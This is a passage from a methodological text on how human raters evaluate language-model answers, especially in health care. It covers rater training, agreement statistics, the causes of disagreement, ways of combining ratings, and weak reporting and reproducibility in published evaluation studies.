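Tam and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a hypothetical emergency department that wants a language model to summarise clinical notes. Four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist get two hours of training, then rate ten summaries against the original records. They discuss their differences, the team updates the guideline, and the raters then spend two weeks on the final evaluation. The example is not evidence that two hours of training or ten summaries are enough.

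Rating ten answers can reveal unclear rules, but ten are too few to show whether raters have reached the target. Suppose two raters give yes-or-no verdicts on an even mix of good and bad answers, and their true kappa is 0.6, so they agree on 80% of answers in the long run. To reach a kappa of 0.7 on a set of ten, they must agree on at least nine. They have a 38% chance of passing any one round and a 76% chance of passing at least one of three, even if they learn nothing from the training between rounds. With 50 answers per round, the chance of passing a given round falls to 19%. A team that keeps testing until its raters pass should therefore confirm the result on a larger set of new answers.

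The target also needs a more exact definition. Seven raters form 21 pairs, and Tam and colleagues don't specify whether every pair has to reach 0.7 or only the average. They also don't specify whether raters should get new answers each time they repeat the exercise.

### Two real training programmes

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, tested six models on 20 questions about a rare disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Three specialists attended a training session and received a manual that described each criterion, with examples and advice on interpreting answers. They rated all 120 answers independently, in random order, without knowing which model had written them. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.535 for humanity (attention to the patient's feelings and dignity) to 0.759 for completeness.

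Those are respectable figures for one person's ratings, but the study had no untrained raters for comparison, so the training's contribution is unknown. The three specialists worked at the same hospital and had helped choose the questions, so they may already have shared many standards.

Their safety ratings show how hard such standards are for outsiders to interpret. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that 336 of the 360 ratings were 4s, 24 were 3s and none were 5s. The scale reserved a 5 for completely safe answers with no potential risks. The specialists may have found a small risk in every answer, or come to share a rule that no answer deserves a 5. Raters at another hospital could read the same definition less literally and give mostly 5s.

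Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training three contributors to label how research papers report human evaluation, and their method would also suit labelling model answers. The training began with a group meeting to explain the guideline. Each contributor then labelled the same ten papers alone. The two lead authors compared these labels with their own, discussed the differences with each contributor one to one, and clarified some definitions as a result. Finally, everyone labelled five papers they had not seen before.

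All the contributors reached 73% agreement. Elsewhere the paper reports 81% for yes-or-no questions, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.54. By the QUEST example, the contributors would have had to train again. Mei and colleagues instead gave each person a separate set of papers and had a lead author check 105 of the papers the others labelled. The check was a sensible precaution because raters who share no material can start to label differently without anyone noticing.

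The contributors' agreement was with the lead authors, who had written the guideline, so it shows how well the contributors learned the lead authors' interpretation. It doesn't show whether other researchers would interpret the questions the same way.

### Does training work?

There is little direct evidence on how training affects people who rate model answers, because most studies train every rater and have no untrained group for comparison. Many results only compare ratings before and after training, and some of the apparent gains are large. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of how to assess trainee doctors' teaching, reports that the ICC between raters rose from 0.04 before training to 0.64 after.

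*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) reports agreement for each round of training. Two people sorted what users said in supportive conversations into nine categories of psychological defence. They labelled ten dialogues per round, then met to discuss disagreements and revise the guideline. Kappa was 0.50, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67 in successive rounds, and 0.64 in the main study. Each round used different dialogues, so the raters couldn't have improved by remembering earlier answers, but some sets may have been easier than others. The raters' labels in the main study were also not fully independent, because both raters started from labels suggested by a software tool and agreed whenever they both accepted a suggestion.

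*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) also examined training, using a task closer to the hospital's. Seven people labelled 20 attributes of language-model answers before and after a workshop on their disagreements. The researchers measured how much each person's agreement with three experts' labels changed between the two rounds. Any improvement could come partly from practice, since no group rated twice without attending the workshop.

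Practice before a study doesn't always lead to good agreement. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, the ICC for the average of three raters was 0.35 in a pilot and 0.23 in the main study. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.23 corresponds to about 0.09 for a single rater. Correcting for differences between the raters' average scores raised the main study's ICC to 0.38. A poor pilot result is a reason to stop and find the cause, because agreement may be even lower in the main study.

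The best-controlled test of rater training with machine-written text is *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers judged whether a person or a language model had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained people did no better than chance with texts from GPT-3. The researchers then recruited new groups and gave each a different kind of brief training. Each group had 390 people, and each person judged five texts.

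| Training | Pay per person | Correct guesses | Krippendorff's alpha, by type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions on what to look for | $1.25 | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | $1.75 | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts, with explanations | $2.25 | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and the improvement was not significant for any single type of text. With the practice texts, the share of comments about a text's content doubled from 25% to 50%, while comments about grammar and style became less common. People were looking at more useful evidence but still judged it badly. The highest alpha in the table, 0.11, came from people who had read the instructions and then judged stories, and they were right exactly half the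 time.

These results suggest that a hospital can't expect much from adding a paragraph of instructions to a web form. They don't show that training fails in general, because guessing who wrote a text is a different task from checking medical advice, and three practice texts are very little training.

Research on rating employees' performance offers stronger evidence for longer training. *Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 review, distinguishes four methods: warning raters about common errors, explaining the criteria, teaching raters to observe behaviour carefully, and frame-of-reference training. In the last method, a trainer describes good and poor performance on each criterion and has raters score a practice case. The trainer then tells them the correct score and explains why it is correct.

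*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The size of the improvement depended on how accuracy was measured. It was among the largest for how well raters tell people apart on each separate quality, which is close to what the hospital needs when it compares answers.

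Warning raters about rating errors is less promising than frame-of-reference training, which shows them what each score looks like. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) cites research in which such warnings gave raters new biases. For example, if a trainer tells Jonas that lenient raters give too many high scores, he may start giving 4s to answers that deserve a 5.

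Another experiment on appraisal, *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. The content of the training made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate. The hospital should therefore spend most of its training time on practice answers with known faults, and tell raters after each one what they missed.

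### Agreement on a local convention

If training can raise agreement without improving accuracy, a team that trains its raters to reach a target kappa may only be teaching them a shared habit. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Common Law Annotations* by having six pairs of researchers develop separate guidelines for the same task. The title compares this to common law, in which courts in different countries build different rules from their own past decisions.

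Each pair of raters used five-point scales to rate chatbots' replies in short conversations for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All the pairs started with the same one-sentence definition of each criterion. Each pair rated 50 replies, then discussed their differences in a recorded half-hour meeting. The target was an average weighted kappa of 0.7.

Groups 1 and 2 repeatedly rated the same 50 replies, in a new order, until they reached the target agreement of 0.7. When they moved on to 50 new replies, agreement fell in both groups, although they needed fewer repeats to reach 0.7 again. Groups 3 to 6 got new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

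Agreement between Groups 1 and 2 was lower than agreement within each group because the two groups used different criteria, as the recordings and guidelines show. For information content, Group 1 looked at how specific a reply was, while Group 2 considered its length and correctness. Groups 3 and 6 counted only new information in the reply itself, so they gave a low score to a relevant reply that added nothing new. Groups 4 and 5 would give such a reply at least a 3.

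The groups also disagreed about humanlikeness. If a chatbot just repeated something from the conversation, Groups 3 and 6 could give it a high score because a person might have written those words. Groups 4 and 5 gave it a low score because people don't usually repeat what someone has just said. Both interpretations make sense, but they could lead to opposite conclusions about a chatbot that repeats itself.

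The researchers then gave the guidelines to crowdworkers, who each used one group's version. To qualify, a crowdworker had to reach an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task. The table shows how well the qualified crowdworkers agreed with one another on the main set of 400 replies.

| Crowdworkers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
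| Both used Group 1's guideline | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used Group 2's guideline | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used Group 1's, the other Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Both used the same guideline, Groups 3 to 6 (average) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Used different guidelines, Groups 3 to 6 (average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Agreement on humanlikeness fell the most when raters used different guidelines. The differences mattered much less for appropriateness, probably because all six groups had asked much the same question, whether the reply made sense in the conversation. But agreement was often poor even among raters who used the same guideline. They had all passed the qualification test, so a kappa above 0.7 on a trial did not guarantee similar agreement later. The researchers may have left much of what they agreed on in their meetings out of the written guidelines.

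Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell an older example from television research. A team at UCLA wanted its raters to agree when they sorted programmes by type of violence. The raters agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

### Fresh answers, before discussion

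The fall in agreement when Groups 1 and 2 moved to new replies shows why a team shouldn't measure agreement on answers its raters have already discussed. Ines may give an answer a 2 the second time because she remembers the group settled on a 2, not because she has learned a rule she can apply to other answers. Changing the order of the answers makes the scores harder to remember but doesn't prevent raters from remembering them.

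Discussion sharply raises measured agreement if the team calculates it after settling disputes. Suppose two raters give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers, each saying yes to 50, and disagree on 40. Their kappa is 0.20. If they then discuss those 40 answers and agree on a verdict for each, kappa rises to 1. But the guideline is no clearer, so two new raters would probably agree about as poorly as the first two did before their discussion.

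*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports the raters' agreement from before discussion, because the settled count alone would hide their disagreements. Two people each looked for corrections in 25 of a model's answers and counted 13 and 11. The totals are close, but the raters disagreed on four of the answers, which is 84% agreement.

In *When support becomes dependence*, two raters calibrated on practice answers that the researchers excluded from the results. The raters then scored every answer in the study independently, and the researchers calculated agreement before anyone resolved the differences. The hospital could follow the same order, but also test whether the raters are ready by having them score another set of new answers between practice and the main study.

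Discussing disagreements can still be useful. If Karim had spotted the danger in the warfarin answer, he could have persuaded Ines and Jonas to change their 5s to 1s. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, two pathologists discussed every answer if their scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale, or if they disagreed about safety or the diagnosis. A third expert decided when they couldn't agree. This procedure may well improve the final scores, but it can give the more senior or stubborn rater more influence, and it doesn't correct mistakes that both raters make.

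### Is a local convention a problem?

One objection to *Common Law Annotations* is that its design encouraged the pairs to diverge. The researchers deliberately kept the starting definitions short so that each pair could develop its own rules. A hospital that starts with detailed anchors would leave its raters fewer rules to invent. The study also had only six pairs, all the raters had co-written the paper, and they rated only short conversations in English. The experiment shows that local conventions can form under these conditions, but not how common they are.

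Without the training, Ines, Jonas and Karim would still each follow a rule about missing warnings, but the rules would be private, and the hospital's scores would mix all three. The team can at least examine and change a shared rule.

A team may also want a local rule. One hospital can decide that a missing warning makes an answer inaccurate, and another can score warnings separately. Both can get reliable and useful ratings, but their accuracy scores aren't directly comparable. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record how they developed their guidelines, including the discussions, and to make the process public. Where recording isn't possible, they recommend detailed notes. Readers can then judge whether the rules make sense, and other teams can use them.

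Writing down every rule has a drawback for criteria that depend on ordinary human judgment. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds but warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can stop raters from using what they know. The hospital needs strict rules for a maximum dose. But if it defined empathy as containing the words "I'm sorry to hear that", its raters would agree almost perfectly, and their ratings would be a poor measure of empathy.

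The hospital could test whether its raters rely on unwritten rules by giving the guideline and 50 new answers to two pharmacists from another hospital who took no part in the training. If the two pharmacists agree with each other but not with Ines, Jonas and Karim, the hospital's raters are probably following such rules. If all five agree, the guideline works for outsiders too, though the scores could still be wrong.

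## What disagreement between raters means

Agreement statistics show how often raters differ but not why. Raters may have been careless or read an unclear guideline in different ways. If a medical question left out a detail, they may have imagined different patients. They may also have judged the same facts differently under the same rules. A team that doesn't know the cause can easily choose the wrong remedy, such as retraining raters when they only needed to know which drug the patient takes.

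Suppose a 68-year-old who takes "blood pressure tablets" asks a model whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The model answers that the patient can take one or two 200 mg tablets with food up to three times a day for a few days, and should see a pharmacist if the pain lasts. Many patients could safely follow this advice, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some blood pressure drugs it can damage the kidneys.

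The hospital adds two pharmacists, Lena and Marek, to its panel. All five raters score the answer on the anchored accuracy scale. Ines, Jonas and Lena give it a 4, for an omission that would not change what the patient does. Karim gives it a 2, for possible harm needing treatment, and Marek gives it a 1, for possible death or lasting injury.

### Four causes and their tests

Jonas may have missed the words "blood pressure tablets". The team can check for carelessness by asking raters to give a reason with each rating and, weeks later, having them judge everyone's reasons without knowing who wrote them. If Jonas no longer accepts his own reason, his 4 was probably a slip.

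In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four raters to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain each choice. At least a month later, the raters still endorsed 89% of their own explanations. But counting each label once per pair, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) had no remaining support from the raters who chose them. Removing the choices that raters no longer endorsed raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. An average of 1.5 different labels per pair remained, so carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. Some raters may also have changed their minds because someone else's explanation persuaded them, rather than because they had made a mistake.

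A cheaper test is to have the same people repeat their ratings. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts that earlier raters had disagreed on, then label them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time and other people's labels 67% of the time. The researchers expected stable differences between people to indicate subjective judgement, and unstable labels to indicate ambiguity or poor work. But when two experts sorted the texts by cause, their categories had no significant relationship with these patterns. The experts also struggled to agree with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Repeating a rating can show that it is unstable, but it doesn't identify the cause.

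An unclear guideline produces a different pattern of disagreement, in which the same raters keep taking the same side. One rater may count any conceivable harm, while another counts only likely harm. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a physician who reviewed split verdicts found that some raters usually penalised nonexistent medical terms, while others usually let them pass. A team that finds such a pattern can write a rule and have the raters apply it to new answers. If the splits disappear, the unclear guideline probably caused them.

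The team can test whether missing information caused the disagreement by adding it to the question. In one version, the patient takes amlodipine and has healthy kidneys. In another, the patient takes ramipril with a diuretic and has kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen much more dangerous. If the panel rates the same answer mostly 4 in the first version and mostly 1 in the second, the pharmacists agree about the medicine and disagreed earlier only because they pictured different patients.

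*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on general questions. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Three people compared each pair of answers. When only the raters saw the context, the share of judgements that matched the majority rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of the increases was statistically significant. When the models also saw the context and wrote new answers, agreement rose significantly for one of three pairs of models, by almost 9 points. GPT-4o overtook Gemini 1.5 Flash in people's judgements only in this second condition. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that context alone makes people agree.

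Disagreement that remains after the other tests is a real difference of judgement. Suppose all five pharmacists know that the patient takes ramipril, has healthy kidneys and wants ibuprofen for three days. They apply the same rule about likely harm and stand by their reasons a month later. If Ines still accepts the risk and Marek doesn't, more training may only teach one of them to give the other's rating.

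Disagreements between raters often have more than one cause. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists judged whether evidence supported proposed treatments in 50 lung cancer cases, and disagreed on 16. Seven of the disagreements involved missing information. One oncologist followed the written definitions, which required details of the patient's general fitness and earlier treatment, while the other accepted the genetic evidence without them. Adding the details might have settled these cases, but so might a firmer instruction to follow the definitions. Three other disagreements concerned a drug that was approved but perhaps not the best choice, and two concerned very frail patients. The oncologists agreed on 19 of the 20 cases that the benchmark classed as unsupported, so most of their disagreements were over borderline cases.

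### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. They analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged on one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two judges. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but they chose "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians judging independently at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases. By this calculation, agreement corrected for chance is a little under 0.4.

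To see what made the verdicts vary, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and used this model:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + how easily answers meet the criterion + remainder

The physician part is large if some physicians choose "met" much more often than others, and the criterion part is large if answers meet some criteria much more often than others. The remainder is all the variation that the physician and criterion averages can't predict.

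| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, tied to the single case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The severity of individual raters explains very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 82% of variance left unexplained mixes disagreement between physicians with real differences between answers, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. If two physicians agreed on every case and exactly half the answers met each criterion, neither the physician nor the criterion would explain any variance. The remainder would be 100% even though nobody disagreed.

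The published disagreement rate lets us split the 82% roughly into two parts. When two physicians disagree, their verdicts of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.5. Pairs of physicians disagreed 22% of the time on average, so the variance within cases is about 0.11. After subtracting the small part due to physicians, disagreement about the same case accounts for about 59% of the total variance, and differences between answers on the same criterion account for about 23%.

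A second analysis examined which cases physicians split on. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, and none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties was significant. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a statistical model that used features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording identified the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

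Disagreement peaked on answers of middling quality. The researchers measured quality by the pass rate, which is how often physicians chose "met". Physicians split on 38.5% of cases with a pass rate below half, but on 1.9% of those with a pass rate above 94%. The fitted curve for disagreement also falls for the worst answers. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a split between two physicians adds one "met" and one "not met", which pulls the pass rate towards the middle. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8%.

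### Missing context and medical ambiguity

In a separate process, physicians also labeled why a HealthBench question is uncertain. Some uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, such as "blood pressure tablets" without the drug's name, and a follow-up question could remove it. Other uncertainty is inherent in medicine. Physicians may know everything relevant about a patient and still lack evidence about which of two treatments is better.

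| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only inherent medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed. Inherent ambiguity had no detectable effect, plausibly because physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should state the uncertainty.

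These categories explained only about 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. Across all three groups, physicians disagreed in about 19% of cases. Knowing that a question lacks context raises the predicted chance of disagreement to 28%, and knowing that it doesn't lowers the chance to 13%. Neither prediction helps much with a single case, because physicians still agree on most questions that lack context and disagree on some that don't.

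Better questions could still reduce disagreement substantially. If they cut the 28% to 13%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 splits in this part of the data, or three in ten, would disappear. This assumes that the extra splits came from missing context and not from physicians applying harder criteria to those questions.

No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how many of the other disagreements came from carelessness. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and matched their own earlier verdicts only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of the remaining disagreement would have no stable cause.

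### Combining split ratings

A team that needs one score for the ibuprofen answer can get very different results from the same five ratings.

| Method | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | Nobody chose 3, and five 3s would give the same result |
| Median | 4 | How low Karim and Marek rated the answer |
| Majority vote | 4 | The size of the minority and the harm it feared |
| Discussion to consensus | 4 or 2, depending on who persuades whom | The original split |
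| Full distribution | 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 | The reasons, and whether to approve the answer |

The mean is 3, which stands for mild and brief harm, a rating none of the pharmacists chose. The median and the majority vote both stay at 4 whatever Karim and Marek choose. These two methods can also differ. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1 have a median of 3 but no majority, and the most common rating is 5.

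Majority voting is a particularly poor way to find rare dangers. Suppose each of five pharmacists independently has a 30% chance of noticing a harmful drug interaction. A majority will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one will notice it 83% of the time. The hospital could therefore send every answer that any pharmacist rated 1 or 2 for a further check. Failing all those answers automatically would be too strict, because if each pharmacist wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, at least one of the five will flag 23% of them.

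If discussion lowers the score to 2, the team should still keep the original ratings, which show that three of its five pharmacists missed the danger.

Even the full distribution of ratings can mislead if raters had to pick one option. Ines and Marek might both think the answer deserves a 4 for some patients and a 1 for others, but appear to disagree because Ines picks the 4 and Marek the 1. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. In their study of toxic comments, the LLM judge they chose the usual way, using forced-choice ratings, performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

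### Is disagreement noise or information?

Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that researchers should preserve disagreement between raters. They note that "bias" can mean distance from the average or prejudice against a group, and that researchers often confuse the two. If most raters don't recognise an insult aimed at a small community, a rater from that community will be far from the average because she knows more. A majority vote then discards the best-informed rating. Recruiting a more diverse panel doesn't solve this problem if the majority still decides.

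In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which people compared everyday chatbot answers, and found opposing preferences in 39% and 24% of the comparisons. In samples of these disagreements, the length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, but errors in the answers did so in only 14% and 24%. Reward models trained on majority votes favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed, so a developer who trains on such votes teaches the model to score answers as if everyone shared the majority's preference.

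Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and treat preserving this variety as an end in itself. They accept that some decisions need a single outcome, and compare these to the binding rulings of a court that decides by majority but records dissenting opinions.

The opposing argument is that a score shouldn't depend on who gives it, just as a patient asking whether a dose is safe should get the same answer from any pharmacist. Borgohain and Mariathas take their categories from *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who call such variability "a flaw in human judgment" in the subtitle. On this view, a careless 4 is a mistake and shouldn't be recorded as a perspective. The crowdworkers who contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time can't have been expressing stable views every time.

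Keeping disagreement in the data also costs more, because it takes many raters to show how opinion is distributed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports simulations in which the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one dataset, and from 9 to 20 for another, once the researchers accounted for each rater's habits across items. Most hospitals couldn't find even 20 pharmacists to rate each answer.

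Data alone can't settle the dispute, because the results depend on what researchers count as an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI* in two ways. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between sentence pairs than between raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the statistical model's scale. When they counted only labels that raters later rejected themselves, almost all the variation was between raters (1.19, against 0.05 between sentence pairs). These estimates are imprecise because there were only four raters.

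The case for reducing disagreement, rather than keeping it, is stronger for drug doses than for tone. Fleisig and colleagues accept that medical questions need raters with medical training, and recommend checking raters with items on which no reasonable person would disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method that filters out spam ratings but keeps consistent differences between groups of raters. A hospital with five pharmacists has too few raters to use this method, but it can correct slips, clarify the guideline and supply missing facts before treating any remaining disagreement as a difference of judgement.

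The pharmacists' disagreement about the ibuprofen answer also suggests a way to improve the model. Fleisig and colleagues note that a new answer can sometimes satisfy people who disagreed about the old one. If the model first asked which blood pressure tablets the patient takes and whether they have kidney problems, all five pharmacists might give the new answer a 5.

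## What published studies leave out

The checks described so far all depend on details of how people produced the ratings. A reader has to know who rated which answers to find out whether one severe rater decided a result, and how often the raters used each option to interpret a kappa. The hospital has these details for its own study, but for other studies it has only what was published.

### How much papers report

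Mei and colleagues examined what natural language processing papers report about human ratings. They used language models to search 9,172 papers from the field's main conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 1,891 in which people judged longer generated texts. They then checked a sample from 2024 and 2025 by hand, discarded the false matches, and kept 284. For each paper, a coder recorded whether it covered 20 items that help others repeat or interpret the ratings. The table shows 15 of these items.

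| Item | Papers that covered it |
|---|---|
| Criteria that people rated | 98% |
| Number of answers rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Reason for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Guideline or instructions for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the team settled disagreements | 31% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Picture or code of the rating form | 28% |
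| Steps to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot | 22% |
| Limitations of the human rating | 18% |
| Number of answers behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 10% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper covered seven of the 20 items. Only five papers covered more than 13, and none covered them all.

Twenty items is too high a target for most studies. Mei and colleagues expect about 15 or 16 to apply. For example, a panel that settles every score by discussion may have no useful agreement figure to report. Some items also depend on whether the team did something at all, so a paper scores lower if the team never filtered out careless raters, even though it had no filtering to describe.

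Lenient coding has the opposite effect. Coders gave credit for any information about an item, however little, so the 52% for guidelines includes papers whose instructions would be too vague to use.

Agreement between the coders was modest, with a kappa of about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions. For multiple-choice questions, the paper gives kappas of 0.46 and 0.52 in one place and 0.25 to 0.3 in another. These figures come from only five papers, so the percentages in the middle of the table could be several points off. The lowest percentages are probably more reliable. The coders differed from the lead authors on 19% of yes-or-no answers. If they had wrongly ticked 19% of the missing details on every item, every item would have scored at least 19%, but seven of the 20 scored lower.

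Authors seldom warn readers about these gaps. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which analyses the limitations reported in natural language processing papers, found that only 181 papers (1.1%) mentioned obstacles to repeating the work, such as missing documentation or incomplete code.

### How many raters and how many answers

Mei and colleagues found a median of three raters and 170 rated items among the papers that reported these numbers. The number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. Health-care studies were smaller, according to Tam and colleagues' review of 142 studies.

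| Use of the language model | Median raters | Median answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 2 | 22 |
| Medical education and exams | 3 | 50 |
| Patient education | 4 | 48 |
| Patients' questions | 3 | 50 |

Clinical decision support, where an answer may influence a patient's treatment, had the smallest panels. Tam and colleagues suggest this is because qualified raters are hard to recruit and expensive. Of the 71 studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed, 22 had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. The other three did not describe their panels clearly enough to classify.

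A sample of 22 answers can easily miss rare dangerous ones. If 5% of a model's answers are dangerous, there is a 32% chance that a sample of 22 will include none of them. Small samples also make it hard to compare models. If Model A is right 80% of the time and Model B 90%, an ordinary significance test on 22 answers from each would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 200 answers from each model, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same questions. None of the 284 papers used this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to choose its sample size.

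### Not reported or not done?

Few of the health-care papers that Tam and colleagues reviewed described a checklist for raters, and the papers did not give enough detail to show whether raters had been adequately trained. Most did not mention blinding. The researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them, which a fuller methods section would fix, or they may have skipped them, which would require a better study.

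To find out which it is, someone has to ask the authors. Belz, Thomson and colleagues did this for ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat published rating studies, and obtained details of 28 experiments (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, 2023). In a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), they examined a random sample of 26 other experiments using only public information.

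| Detail | Clear from public information (of 26) | Clear with authors' help (of 28) | What the authors' help revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training session | 1 | 24 | None of the 24 had one |
| Practice task | 2 | 24 | 1 had one, 23 did not |
| More than basic instructions | 3 | 23 | 8 had them, 15 did not |
| Definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 | 17 had them, 3 did not |

Raters had usually received no training if the paper didn't mention any, but they had often received definitions that the paper left out. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the 22% of papers that described quality procedures may therefore be close to the share that used any, while more than 52% probably gave their raters some kind of guideline.

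This inference is rough because the two samples contain different experiments, and authors who answer emails may run better studies than those who don't. The first paper also has a table listing four experiments whose raters had both training and expertise, which conflicts with its count of zero experiments with training sessions. The researchers excluded studies with highly specialised raters such as doctors, so the pattern may not hold in health care. However, some of the studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed named insufficient training as a cause of inconsistent ratings.

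Even the details that papers do report can mislead. Some papers described their raters as experts, but when Belz and colleagues asked, the researchers said these raters were graduate students or co-workers. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half of the papers that described their raters called them experts, and the coders had no way to check.

### Attempts to repeat published studies

ReproHum's organisers began with 177 papers published between 2018 and 2022. They removed papers that reported no new human evaluation, and those whose evaluation would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat or had other barriers, such as needing specialised raters, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these had published enough information for someone else to repeat the rating. In a random sample of 20 papers, one (5%) had done so. The organisers emailed all 116 author teams and 45 replied. Twenty supplied enough to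 continue, and after further questions the organisers had full details for experiments from only 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

The organisers then chose six experiments to repeat, and found problems in five of them as they went through the files. Across the experiments, the problems included:

- wrong figures in the paper, which made systems look better or worse than they were;
- answers in a fixed order, because the code that should have shuffled them didn't work;
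- attention checks for some raters but not others;
- scores taken from one preferred rater instead of an average.

In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz reported flaws in every experiment they selected. These included coding errors, such as loading the wrong system's outputs for people to rate.

The project went ahead with a larger set of studies, correcting and standardising them where necessary. The 2025 overview by Belz and colleagues compares original and repeated scores for 26 experiments. It measures the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for having only two or three scores. A result up to about 10 counts as good, up to about 30 as medium, and above that as poor. With cut-offs at exactly 10 and 30, eight experiments counted as good, 13 as medium and five as poor.

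One of the closest matches between an original study and its repeats came when people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. The leading system scored 58 in the original study and 57 in both repeats, and all four systems kept their order. In a study of rewriting sentences in a new style, raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how well each system preserved the meaning. The system that ranked first of six in the original study, with 90.29, ranked last in the repeat, with 45.81.

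A medium result doesn't necessarily overturn a study's conclusion. In the study of questions about children's stories, the result was 25.85 and every score fell, but the order stayed the same. But none of the earlier repeats covered in the 2023 companion paper kept all the original rankings, although some rankings on single criteria survived.

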